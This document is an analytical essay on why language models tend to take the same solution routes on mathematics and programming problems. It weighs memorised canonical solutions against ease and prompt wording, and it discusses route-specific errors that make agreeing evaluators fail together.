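The canonical solution to a problem is the published solution that people most often copy and teach. Suppose a problem has two equally good routes. A model that works out the answer for itself picks either route with equal probability and succeeds 70% of the time. If it instead recalls the canonical solution on 60% of its attempts, and recalls it correctly, its accuracy is

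$$0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88,$$

and it takes the canonical route with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. For two such models, the same-route probability rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Memory has made them look both more capable and more alike.

The effect is larger if the models have memorised the same problems. Suppose both always recall the solution to the same 60% of problems and never recall the others. Their accuracy is still 0.88, but their average same-route probability is now 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

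Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, provide some evidence of the effect on accuracy. They altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. The simple alteration, usually a change of numbers, leaves the original method usable, while the hard alteration makes it fail. MATH has one set of problems intended for training models and another for testing them, so they could compare problems from each.

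| Model | Original, training part | Original, test part | Simple alteration, training part | Simple alteration, test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% | 24.4% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B scored 27 points higher on MATH's training problems than on its test problems, but this gap disappeared when the problems were changed in a way that kept the solution method the same. The model had apparently learned those particular problems rather than how to solve them. Llama's gap fell from 21 points to 9. o1-mini had no gap, but both sets of problems are public, so it could have been trained on either.

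A model can also remember a method without the text of a solution, and this kind of memory is more relevant to routes. Among responses that gave the original problem's answer to a hard alteration of it, Huang and colleagues found only one, from a small model, that was identical to the model's response to the original problem. Searching traces for copied text would therefore miss most of the influence that published solutions may have on the choice of route.

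### Popularity doesn't separate ease from memory

Models may favour the routes that people use most because they copied them or because those routes are easier. People also prefer easy routes, and publish and teach them more often, so ease can make a route popular with both people and models even if the models never saw a published solution. The correlation of 0.695 that Jangra and Muresan found between models' preferences and human popularity is compatible with both explanations.

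Problems whose popular route is not the easiest would be more informative. For example, a student who has learned the quadratic formula might apply it to *x*² − 10*x* + 25 = 0, although the left side is just (*x* − 5)². If models also used the formula here, ease would be a poor explanation for their choice. Such problems may be rare in contest archives, so researchers will often need to run experiments. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

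| Test | Ease | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tell models which route to use | The default route succeeds more often or costs less | The default route may be no better than the others |
| Use problems published after training | Convergence stays about the same | Convergence falls |
| Alter the problem so that the canonical route fails or costs more | Models change route | Models keep the canonical route |
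| Vary the training data | The easier route wins in every mixture | The most common route wins |

### Telling models which route to use

In an imposed-route test, researchers ask a model to solve the same problem many times by each route, and record how often it succeeds and how many tokens it uses. They compare these results with the route the model takes when none is assigned. They also have to check which route each trace follows, since the model may not follow the instruction. In DivAlgo, naming a model's less usual paradigm raised that paradigm's share only to 34.7%. Dropping the traces that don't follow the assigned route could bias the result, because a model may abandon a route when it is going badly.

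Telling a model which route to use can also remove part of the work. Matching is a short solution to the tower problem once someone suggests putting the unused cube on top, but a model may need a long search to think of that. A full plan would make matching look much easier than it is for a model working alone. Researchers could test both a bare label ("find a one-to-one matching") and a full plan, then compare the results to estimate how much of the difficulty lies in finding the route.

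The closest existing test, in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave two small models (Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) one strategy at a time as guidance and measured how often they reached the correct answer. The strategies that appeared most often in human or model solutions did not always work best. For example, guidance about similar triangles or prime factorisation worked more reliably when it came from human solutions, although models used these strategies less.

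This counts against the idea that solvers use whatever works best, but not decisively. The guidance was only a suggestion, so a model could have reached the answer by another route. The results also combine many problems under broad strategy names, and a strategy can have a low success rate because solvers reserve it for hard problems. Comparing routes requires success rates for different routes on the *same* problem.

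The same paper describes a system trained to choose up to five strategy hints for each problem. With the hints, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 8.2% to 13.1% on a harder set. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also produced fewer tokens when given hints. These models evidently don't always find the best strategy they can carry out. However, a hint may help by supplying an idea the model lacked, in which case its original strategy could still have been the best one available to it.

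Even if the default route does turn out to be best, memory may still be the underlying cause. A model that has seen thousands of casework solutions will probably be better at casework, which is then a sensible choice because of the training data. An imposed-route test can show whether a model's choice suits its abilities, but not where those abilities came from.

### Problems published after training

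If models still converge on problems published after their training, their convergence doesn't depend on having seen a solution to the exact problem. But they may be recalling a standard technique they learned from similar problems.

A fall in convergence on new problems is also hard to interpret, because those problems may be harder or have more workable routes. Researchers can reduce this difficulty by giving the same problems to models trained before and after the problems were published. In an invented example, pairs of models trained before a contest take the same route on 70% of older problems and 60% of the contest's problems. For pairs trained after the contest, the figures are 74% and 72%. The drop is 10 points for the first group and 2 for the second, so exposure to the contest's solutions may have raised the second group's convergence on those problems by about 8 points.

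The calculation assumes that no other difference in the newer models affects their agreement more on the contest than on the older problems. Better geometry skills, for instance, could have a larger effect if the contest contains a lot of geometry. Repeating the comparison over several contests would reduce this problem. No published study appears to have measured same-route probabilities in this way.

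### Altering the problem

The tower problem is easy to alter so that matching fails. Ask for towers of height 7 instead of 8, with the same nine cubes. Two cubes are now left over. If they have the same colour, there is one way to put them back on top, but if they have different colours there are two. The arrangements of nine cubes therefore count some towers twice. Casework still works, with six cases for the two unused cubes:

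$$35+105+210+105+140+210=805.$$

A model that matches towers with arrangements of all nine cubes, as before, will answer 1260, which is the answer to the original problem.

Two more versions of the problem would act as controls. The first has 3 red cubes instead of 2 and towers of height 9. One cube is still left over and both routes work, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had memorised the original numbers. The second has six colours, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cubes respectively, and towers of height 20, which also leave out one cube. Casework now needs six calculations, while matching still needs one. A model that chooses the route with fewer calculations should use matching more often here, while one that repeats a remembered casework solution should not.

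An answer of 1260 to the height-7 problem wouldn't prove that a model remembered the original, because a solver who had never seen the original could also overlook the double counting. Researchers would need to show that the mistake is more common among models that know the original, or more common on this problem than on an equally difficult one that doesn't resemble a famous problem.

Huang and colleagues' hard alterations are the largest test of this kind in mathematics. Twelve annotators, all PhD students, changed each problem as little as possible while making its original method fail. All 18 models did worse on the results:

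| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The drop doesn't show how much memory contributed, because the altered problems also require more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. With only 20 cases per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and 9% to 49% for Claude.

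One of their examples does show a model keeping a method that no longer fits. Ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120 = 1/12. The altered problem has the three give presentations in a set order, and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be the one in the middle. This is true in 2 of the 6 possible orders, so the answer is

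$$\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{2}{6}=\frac{1}{36}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this reduction.

Another example from the paper has less to do with the route. The original problem is to find all integer solutions to an equation, and the altered one is to find the smallest. o1-mini found 10 and 13 and gave both, although the correct answer was only 10. It seems to have remembered the original's requirement, since its method found the right number. A study of routes should count such errors separately.

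Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models with the simple alterations. On the hard ones, it corrected 24 to 40% of the larger models' errors but also caused new errors, at a reported rate of 18 to 40%. Most models gained less than five points overall. This evidence is useful because the experimenters controlled the exposure, and the same model sometimes failed an altered problem only after seeing the solution to the original. But a solution in the prompt is much more prominent than one among billions of training documents, so the effect of training could be smaller.

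### Newer evidence from altered problems and riddles

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the influence of the original problem's solution in models' reasoning traces. They used 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one problem, *z* is defined as a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number, as in the familiar version.

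For each paragraph *rᵢ* of a trace, Jang and colleagues used embeddings to test whether it was more similar to the original solution or to the correct solution of the altered problem. Their contamination ratio is the share of the *P* paragraphs that are closer to the original:

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbf 1\left[\cos(r_i,r_{\text{orig}})>\cos(r_i,r_{\text{alt}})\right].$$

Accuracy hardly changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. Models can evidently start on the familiar route and recover. But Lee and colleagues found that embeddings also depend on wording, so some paragraphs may count as contaminated only because they use the original's notation.

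Jang and colleagues tried to separate this habit from misreading by counting only responses in which a language model judged that the solver had understood the new conditions. Among these responses, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was correct 59% of the time on the altered AIME problems, while QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, was correct 49% of the time. On the altered MATH problems, the figures were 56% and 48%. Each figure is uncertain by 6 to 8 points, so this is only suggestive evidence that reasoning training makes models keep to familiar methods.

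Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 30 pairs of original and altered riddles ten times each, with extended reasoning switched off.

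| Solvers | Correct on riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, and this accounted for 91% of their errors on that set. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the literal reading, so the habit isn't universal. Models might also do better with extended reasoning. Deciding whether a riddle has a trick is much simpler than choosing a route through a contest problem.

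To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) but less likely to solve its altered, literal version (odds ratio 0.76). Ease doesn't readily explain this pattern, since it's not obvious why a riddle being easy would make the literal version harder. However, this is a correlation, and the riddles that models have memorised best may also be the ones whose wording most strongly suggests a trick.

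These errors are arguably not a failure to choose well. If nearly every text that looks like a riddle needs a trick, looking for one is a good bet. Lieder and Griffiths' account also allows for such errors, because people predict a strategy's success from features of the problem, and those features can mislead them. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever one calls this behavior, the models don't check whether the content requires a trick. Memory and rational choice can therefore be parts of one process that leads to convergence, in which models learn from similar data which route usually works, then make the same bet on a problem where it doesn't. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes this tendency to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a default response when the situation requires it.

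### Models with known training data

The most direct test is to control a model's training data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical documents and three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in recognisably different formats, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to GSM8K problems, and tracked which format the models used.

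In nearly every case, a model soon settled on one format, usually the one that had given the most correct answers beforehand, even if it was not the most common. In one mixture, a 150-million-parameter model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. TinyGSM was more accurate, and within one pass through the training problems the model was using it almost exclusively.

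When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate. The extra exposure to OpenMathInstruct1 outweighed TinyGSM's greater accuracy, so this time the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its final accuracy was lower.

Exposure didn't determine the outcome either. Billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture of all three sets tended to settle on ordinary language, while the 150-million-parameter models settled on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better able to solve problems in words, while the smaller ones relied on simple code. This fits the prediction that models with different strengths will tend to use different routes.

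These results concern formats, not routes. A program and a paragraph can express the same calculation, so a similar experiment on routes would need training sets containing matching and casework solutions to the same problems, all written in the same style. The models are also tiny by current standards.

### When both causes operate

Ease and exposure can add up. One simple model gives each a separate effect on the log-odds of taking a route:

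$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,E+c\,X,$$

where *E* is the route's advantage in ease and *X* its advantage in exposure. Suppose that either advantage alone would lead a model to take the route 75% of the time, which means odds of 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The same-route probability for two such models is 0.625 with either cause alone and 0.82 with both. Asking which cause explains the 82% then has no single answer, although removing either one would reduce it by the same amount.

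Training that rewards correct answers provides another way to converge. Imagine that a model repeatedly solves problems, keeps its correct solutions and learns to reproduce their mix of routes. If route *i* has share *pᵢ* and success rate *sᵢ*, its share after one round is

$$p_i'=\frac{p_is_i}{\sum_jp_js_j}.$$

If the two routes succeed 90% and 80% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of taking the more reliable one by 9/8. A model that starts at 50–50 takes the more reliable route more than 90% of the time after 19 rounds. A model whose training data favoured the less reliable route by 80 to 20 needs 31 rounds to reach that point. The two models take the same route half the time at the start and 89% of the time after 31 rounds, although their original data differed and neither compares the routes when it solves a problem.

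In this idealised version, training always ends up favouring the more reliable route. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with extra OpenMathInstruct1 data shows that real training can settle on the less accurate option. Lee and colleagues measured a fall in the number of routes after reinforcement learning, which is compatible with either outcome because they did not report whether the surviving routes were the most reliable.

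An experiment could separate the effect of a route's ease from the effect of exposure to it by training small models on invented problems with two routes. The shorter route would be more common in half of the training sets, and the longer route in the other half. Some models would then also receive reinforcement learning. If models favored the longer route wherever it was more common, exposure would be the main cause. If they favored it only before reinforcement learning, exposure would have set the initial habit and the reward would have shifted them to the shorter route.

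## How the wording of a problem steers the choice of route

A solver's choice of route can also depend on how the problem is worded. The notation, the story or the order of the facts can suggest a method even when the mathematics stays the same. Here is one problem in two wordings:

- **Algebraic:** Find the smallest value of √(*x*² + 1) + √((4 − *x*)² + 4) for real *x*.
- **Geometric:** A walker is 1 km from a straight river, and her camp is 2 km from it on the same side. The points on the river nearest to her and to the camp are 4 km apart. How long is the shortest walk to the camp that stops at the river for water?

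If the walker reaches the river *x* km along from the point nearest to her, the length of her walk is the expression in the algebraic wording. That wording suggests calculus, and setting the derivative to zero gives *x* = 4/3 and a minimum of 5/3 + 10/3 = 5. The geometric wording suggests reflecting the camp in the river. The reflection doesn't change the length of any walk, and the shortest walk to the mirror image is a straight line of length √(4² + 3²) = 5.

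Smaller changes might have a similar effect. The table gives invented versions of the tower problem, which nobody has tested on models.

| Feature | May suggest matching | May suggest casework |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The child stacks all nine cubes, then removes the top one | The child sets one cube aside, then stacks the other eight |
| Cover story | Nine runners from three teams finish a race, and a newspaper lists the teams of the first eight | A coach drops one of nine runners, then lists the teams of the other eight in running order |
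| Diagram | A stack of nine cubes, the top one in dotted outline | Three piles of eight cubes, each missing a different colour |
| Named principle | One-to-one correspondence | The addition principle |
| Form of the answer | A single fraction | A sum of three terms |

The first version in the matching column almost gives the solution away, so a rewording can easily become a hint.

### Cover stories and earlier problems

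Psychologists call problems with the same structure but different stories isomorphs. Hayes and Simon (1976) and Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) showed that isomorphs can differ greatly in difficulty, as *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. Later experiments also examined the choice of solution route.

Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2017), in *The nature of quantities influences the representation of arithmetic problems*, used problems such as these:

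- The 5 Richards and the Roberts make 14 people at a hotel. The Dumas family has 3 fewer people than the Richards. How many people are the Roberts and the Dumas together?
- Antoine took painting classes for 5 years and stopped at 14. Jean started at the same age and took classes for 3 years less. How old was he when he stopped?

Both problems have a three-step solution (14 − 5 = 9, 5 − 3 = 2, 9 + 2 = 11) and a one-step solution (14 − 3 = 11). Gros and colleagues asked 59 children and 52 adults to use as few operations as possible. Children found the one-step solution 39% of the time when the problem was about durations, heights or floors, but only 8% of the time when it was about prices, weights or numbers of things. Adults found it 46% and 25% of the time. Because participants were asked to use few operations, these figures measure how easily they found the short route, not which route they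 take by default.

Teaching the short route didn't remove the effect. In *Robustness of semantic encoding effects in a transfer task*, Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2015) gave 110 children two worked examples of the short route and told them that it solved every problem in the booklet. On the problems closest to the examples, 89% of correct solutions used this route when the quantity was a distance or temperature, compared with 50% when it was a price or weight. (The published standard deviations are too large for scores of 0 and 1, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.) The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes a 2019 experiment in which the story also influenced mathematical experts, though less strongly.

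Earlier problems can also influence the route. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes a 1942 experiment in which Luchins gave people 11 problems about measuring water with three jars. For example, to get 100 litres from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres, a solver can fill the 127-litre jar, then pour off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. Someone who has solved several such problems may use the same method to get 20 litres from jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres, although they could just fill the 23-litre jar and pour off 3 litres. This is called the Einstellung effect, or mental set.

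Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested whether earlier problems affect how a model solves later ones. They gave three older models six sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, and six without one, and varied which kind came first. The order didn't affect the number of steps in correct solutions. But correct solutions to both kinds of sum always had three steps with step-by-step reasoning and one without it, so the number of steps was probably too crude a measure to detect a change of method. Until there is better evidence, researchers should give each problem in a new conversation.

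### Incidental text in programming prompts

The largest test of how wording affects a language model's choice of route used coding tasks. Narula and colleagues kept the specification of each task fixed and changed the text around it. They used eight textbook tasks, such as calculating Fibonacci numbers, and three applied ones, such as limiting how many requests a server accepts. The main experiment produced 46,535 programs. A classifier turned each program into a syntax tree, which records how its loops, function calls and other parts fit together, and looked for patterns typical of each family of algorithms. Jangra and Muresan point out that people have to specify these patterns by hand for every task, which limits how many tasks such a study can cover.

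Some of the added text was relevant to the choice of algorithm. For example, one prompt asked for low memory use, and another gave the model the persona of a professor who prefers "algorithms with proven bounds". Other text was irrelevant, such as a team name, a project code name, a colour or a random identifier. For each model, task and type of text, Narula and colleagues measured the largest difference in any algorithm's share between two versions of the prompt. The results below are for five commercial models.

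| Added text | Mean difference | Median difference | Share of cases above 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (persona, priority, project context, imported library) | 67 points | 100 points | 78% |
| Irrelevant (names, colours, identifiers) | 26 points | 0 points | 48% |

Chance probably explains part of the second row, since each type of irrelevant text had nine or ten versions, with only five runs per version. The contrast between the rows is stronger evidence, because each type of relevant text had only five or six versions, which left less room for chance differences.

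Some shifts were very large. When the prompt asked for readable code, 89% of programs for visiting every node of a tree used recursion. None did when it asked for low memory use, and 97% used an explicit stack when it asked for speed. When the prompt described a prototype, 70% of programs for evaluating arithmetic expressions used Python's `eval`, a shortcut that can be unsafe, compared with 6% when it described a job interview.

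The same wording can also lead models to choose different methods. With the professor persona, Claude Sonnet 4 calculated Fibonacci numbers by matrix exponentiation and passed the tests, while Gemini 3 Flash used simple recursion. GPT-5, which had failed with matrix exponentiation under this persona, succeeded in all five runs when the prompt named that algorithm. Narula and colleagues found that when the prompt named an algorithm, the program used it in 118 of 120 runs, counting different names for the same method as a match.

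Narula and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text matters and its surface form adds almost nothing. Their evidence about surface form is weak. They tried four ways of saying that speed was important in the Fibonacci task, and the share of runs using matrix exponentiation ranged from 14% to 41%. These percentages pool 35 runs from 15 model configurations, with five runs from each commercial model, so one model that always chose matrix exponentiation could account for the 14%.

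GPT-4o with the professor persona used three algorithms across five runs of the main experiment. In a later repeat of the same condition, it used a fourth algorithm in all 20 runs. Narula and colleagues suggest that the model offered under that name may have changed. Researchers who compare wordings should therefore run them in random order rather than test each one in a different week.

### Wording effects in mathematics

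Comparable tests in mathematics have mostly measured accuracy. For *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) wrote five versions of each of 25 counting problems. GPT-4 solved 82% of the problems in their usual wording, 94% in formal mathematical language and 70% when they were written as stories. Zhang and colleagues reworded 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and code and tested eight models on them. The models averaged 56.0% accuracy on the original wording, and 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model answered any version correctly.

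Part of that rise comes from having more attempts. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini solved 54.8% of problems at least once in six attempts at the original wording, and 60.3% when it had one attempt at the original and one at each of five paraphrases. The figure was 76.0% with rewrites that set out subgoals, changed the type of question or removed surface detail. A rewrite could have helped by suggesting a better route or by making the same route easier, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

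### Agreement caused by a shared wording

If every model receives the same wording, the wording can make them agree. In Narula and colleagues' Fibonacci task with no persona, two programs drawn at random from the pooled results would use the same algorithm about a third of the time. With the persona of a junior developer, every program the classifier could identify used the same algorithm, so a study that used only that prompt would have found complete convergence.

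The walking problem can illustrate how large this effect might be. The table gives invented probabilities that each of three models solves it with calculus rather than reflection, the only other route.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Geometric | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When two models receive the same wording, they take the same route with an average probability of 0.67. If each model's wording is drawn at random and independently, the average falls to 0.49. In general, with *pᵢw* and *qᵢw* as two models' probabilities of taking route *i* under wording *w*, the difference is

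$$\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_w(p_{iw},q_{iw}),$$

the covariance across wordings, added over the routes. It is positive when a wording moves both models towards the same route and negative when it moves them apart, as the professor persona did with Claude and Gemini. A single wording can therefore make models look either more or less alike than they would be over a range of wordings.

### Crossing wordings with models

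To separate these influences, researchers can give every wording of a problem to every model and run each combination several times. If *μ* is the overall share of one route, its total variance splits exactly into four parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}+\overline{p(1-p)}.$$

The first two parts are the average effects of wording and model. The interaction measures how differently the models respond to the wordings. The last part is chance, meaning variation between runs of one model on one wording. In the example, *μ* is 0.5 and the total is 0.25:

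| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0900 | 36% |
| Model | 0.0067 | 3% |
| Interaction | 0.0067 | 3% |
| Chance | 0.1467 | 59% |

With more than two routes, researchers can calculate the parts for each route and add them up. They should do this separately for each problem, because the route labels differ between problems, and then average the results.

Estimates from a few runs exaggerate the first three parts, because chance differences between the cells are counted as real effects. With 20 runs per cell, chance would add about 0.0024 to the estimated model variance in this example, over a third of the true value. With five runs, it would add 0.0098, more than the true value. Researchers can estimate this excess from the variation within each cell and subtract it.

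Studies of other model outputs have used similar methods. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which covers the use of models to label data, combines the average effect of task design with its interaction with the model, because both affect anyone who chooses a design. Combining the same two effects for wording would give 39% of the variance in the example. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the quality of creative work to the prompt, 41% to the model and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, roughly the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4%, the model for 51% and repeated sampling for 34%. Prompts can evidently affect one feature of a response much more than another, so a study of how wording affects accuracy can't establish how it affects the choice of route.

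*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires interchangeable prompts to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. By this standard, asking for a fraction or a sum in the tower problem is a separate experimental condition.

The set of wordings should also include plain paraphrases that change only names and sentence structure. If routes vary as much among these paraphrases as between the algebraic and geometric versions, the notation and story probably aren't causing the difference between those versions. Coders should label each route without seeing the problem's wording, ideally from a standard summary of the solution, because a solution that mentions a river might look geometric even if it uses calculus.

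### Checking that the wordings are equally difficult

Researchers first need to check that every version of a problem describes the same task. Zhang and colleagues required their rewrites to keep the facts, constraints, goal and form of answer, and to give away no results. Two annotators agreed on whether a rewrite met these rules in 95% of 240 cases. Even so, some of the rewrites seem to change the task. One coding problem was to add a tuple to a list, and GPT-4o-mini failed the test by changing the original list. When the problem was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The rewrite may have helped by clearing up an ambiguity about what the function should return.

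Nikolaiev and colleagues' problems have a similar weakness, because the answer can depend on how a reader interprets the wording. One asks how many ways three girls can divide nine white pearls, and the answer is 55 if the pearls are identical. The story version has three pirates and nine gold bars, and a reader who treats the bars as different objects will get 3⁹ = 19,683. The formal version asks for the number of distinct "sets" from nine draws, with replacement, of three numbered balls. The answer is 55 if repeats count, but 7 if "set" has its usual mathematical meaning. Before a study uses these versions, several people should solve each one independently, and researchers should investigate any differences in their answers.

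Overall success rates alone can't show that two wordings are equally difficult, because the wording may affect success by changing the route. Suppose calculus succeeds 80% of the time and reflection 95%, whichever wording the model receives. With the average route shares in the example, models would succeed in 83% of attempts at the algebraic version and 92% at the geometric one, a nine-point gap due entirely to the choice of route.

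Researchers should therefore test every wording with the route imposed, and compare success rates and solution lengths between wordings separately for each route. An equivalence test can then show whether the differences are small enough to ignore.

The walking problem might well fail this test. A solver who wants to use calculus on the geometric version must first write down the expression, and one who wants to use reflection on the algebraic version must first recognise the square roots as distances. Each wording makes one route easier to start, so solvers who change routes when the wording changes could be saving work as well as following the wording's suggestion. To reduce this difference in work, researchers could put both the story and the expression in every version and change only which comes first.

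## Errors that belong to one route

If several evaluators take the same route and give the same answer, they may all have made the same mistake. The argument for this has four steps:

- The evaluators take the same route.
- That route has its own error, which the other routes don't have.
- Evaluators on that route tend to make the error.
- Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who took different routes.

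A tempting error that arises on one route of an item and not on the others is a route-specific trap.

### A trap in a counting problem

How many four-digit numbers contain a 7? One route counts the complement, the numbers without a 7. There are 9000 four-digit numbers. In a number without a 7, the first digit has 8 possible values (it can't be 0 or 7) and the other three have 9 each, so the answer is

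$$9000-8\times9\times9\times9=9000-5832=3168.$$

The other route splits the numbers by the position of the 7. There are 1000 numbers with a 7 in first place and 900 with a 7 in each of the other places, for a total of 3700. This total is too high because it counts 7127 twice and 7777 four times. A solver can still use casework by splitting on the position of the *first* 7, which gives 1000 + 800 + 720 + 648 = 3168.

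Suppose 30% of solvers who use casework make this error and answer 3700, and nobody makes any other mistake. If two evaluators independently choose casework 90% of the time, each answers 3700 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and both do so with probability 0.27² ≈ 0.073. If one must use casework and the other must use the complement, they never both answer 3700.

That comparison makes variety look better than it is, because the complement route has no trap here. Giving both evaluators the complement would be safer still. But that route could have a trap too. A solver might forget that the first digit can't be 0 when counting the numbers without a 7, and get 9000 − 6561 = 2439. If 30% of solvers made this mistake too, two evaluators on different routes would both be wrong 9% of the time, the same as two on the same route. However, their wrong answers wouldn't match, so anyone comparing them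 would see that something had gone wrong.

How strong the evaluators' agreement is as evidence depends on how likely the trap is to mislead them. The table uses the earlier case in which only casework has a trap and both evaluators choose casework 90% of the time.

| Casework solvers caught by the trap | One evaluator is right | Two evaluators who agree are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
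| 30% | 73% | 88% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 37% | 26% |

Agreement is still useful evidence in the first three rows, though only weakly in the third. In the last row, an answer that two evaluators agree on is less likely to be right than a single evaluator's answer.

### Where the argument can fail

Jangra and Muresan found a preference for popular algorithms in programming, which gives the first step of the argument some support there. In competition mathematics, that step is still an assumption.

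Sharing a route is also harmless if the route doesn't lead to a common mistake. Evaluators who all counted the complement in the four-digit problem would agree on the right answer, so sharing a route can make a group more reliable.

Even when one route leads to a particular error, some models may avoid it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. On one problem, many programs took a number of steps that grew with an input *K*, although a fixed number would have been enough. They all failed the same tests with large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it. Unlike the error in the four-digit problem, this one can't be prevented by working carefully, because the slow algorithm can't be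 made fast enough. The strongest models presumably took another route.

### Why errors correlate across problems

On the four-digit problem, the two evaluators' errors are independent, so the chance that both are wrong is 0.27 × 0.27. Their errors are correlated only across a set of problems, because only some problems have a trap on the evaluators' usual route.

Suppose that on half the problems in a set, casework contains a trap that leads to a wrong answer in 30% of attempts, and on the other half, using the complement contains a trap with the same error rate. Two evaluators choose their routes independently on every problem.

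| Evaluators' habits | Error rate of each | Both wrong on the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both use casework 90% of the time | 15% | 3.69% |
| Both use each route half the time | 15% | 2.25% |
| One uses casework 90% of the time, the other the complement 90% of the time | 15% | 0.81% |

If their errors were independent across the set, both would be wrong on 0.15² = 2.25% of problems. Both evaluators in the top row are wrong more often than this, although neither influences the other. When one is wrong, the other's chance of an error rises from 15% to 24.6%, because the problem probably has its trap on casework.

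Researchers who study software reliability worked out the general result decades ago. They were interested in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe the two main models. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered programs from a single development process. If *θ* is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given test, the probability that two programs both fail is

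$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where the averages are over tests. The variance is positive whenever some tests are harder than others, so two such programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989) allowed the programs to come from different processes, *A* and *B*, which gives

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

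If the tests that are hard for one process are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independence predicts, as in the bottom row of the table. Two evaluators with the same mix of habits can at best match independence.

### Evidence from independently written software

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and the researchers ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight versions failed.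 When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Each program had to produce 241 results per test, and Knight and Leveson counted any wrong result as a failure, so two programs could fail the same test without agreeing on a wrong answer. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced shared failures.

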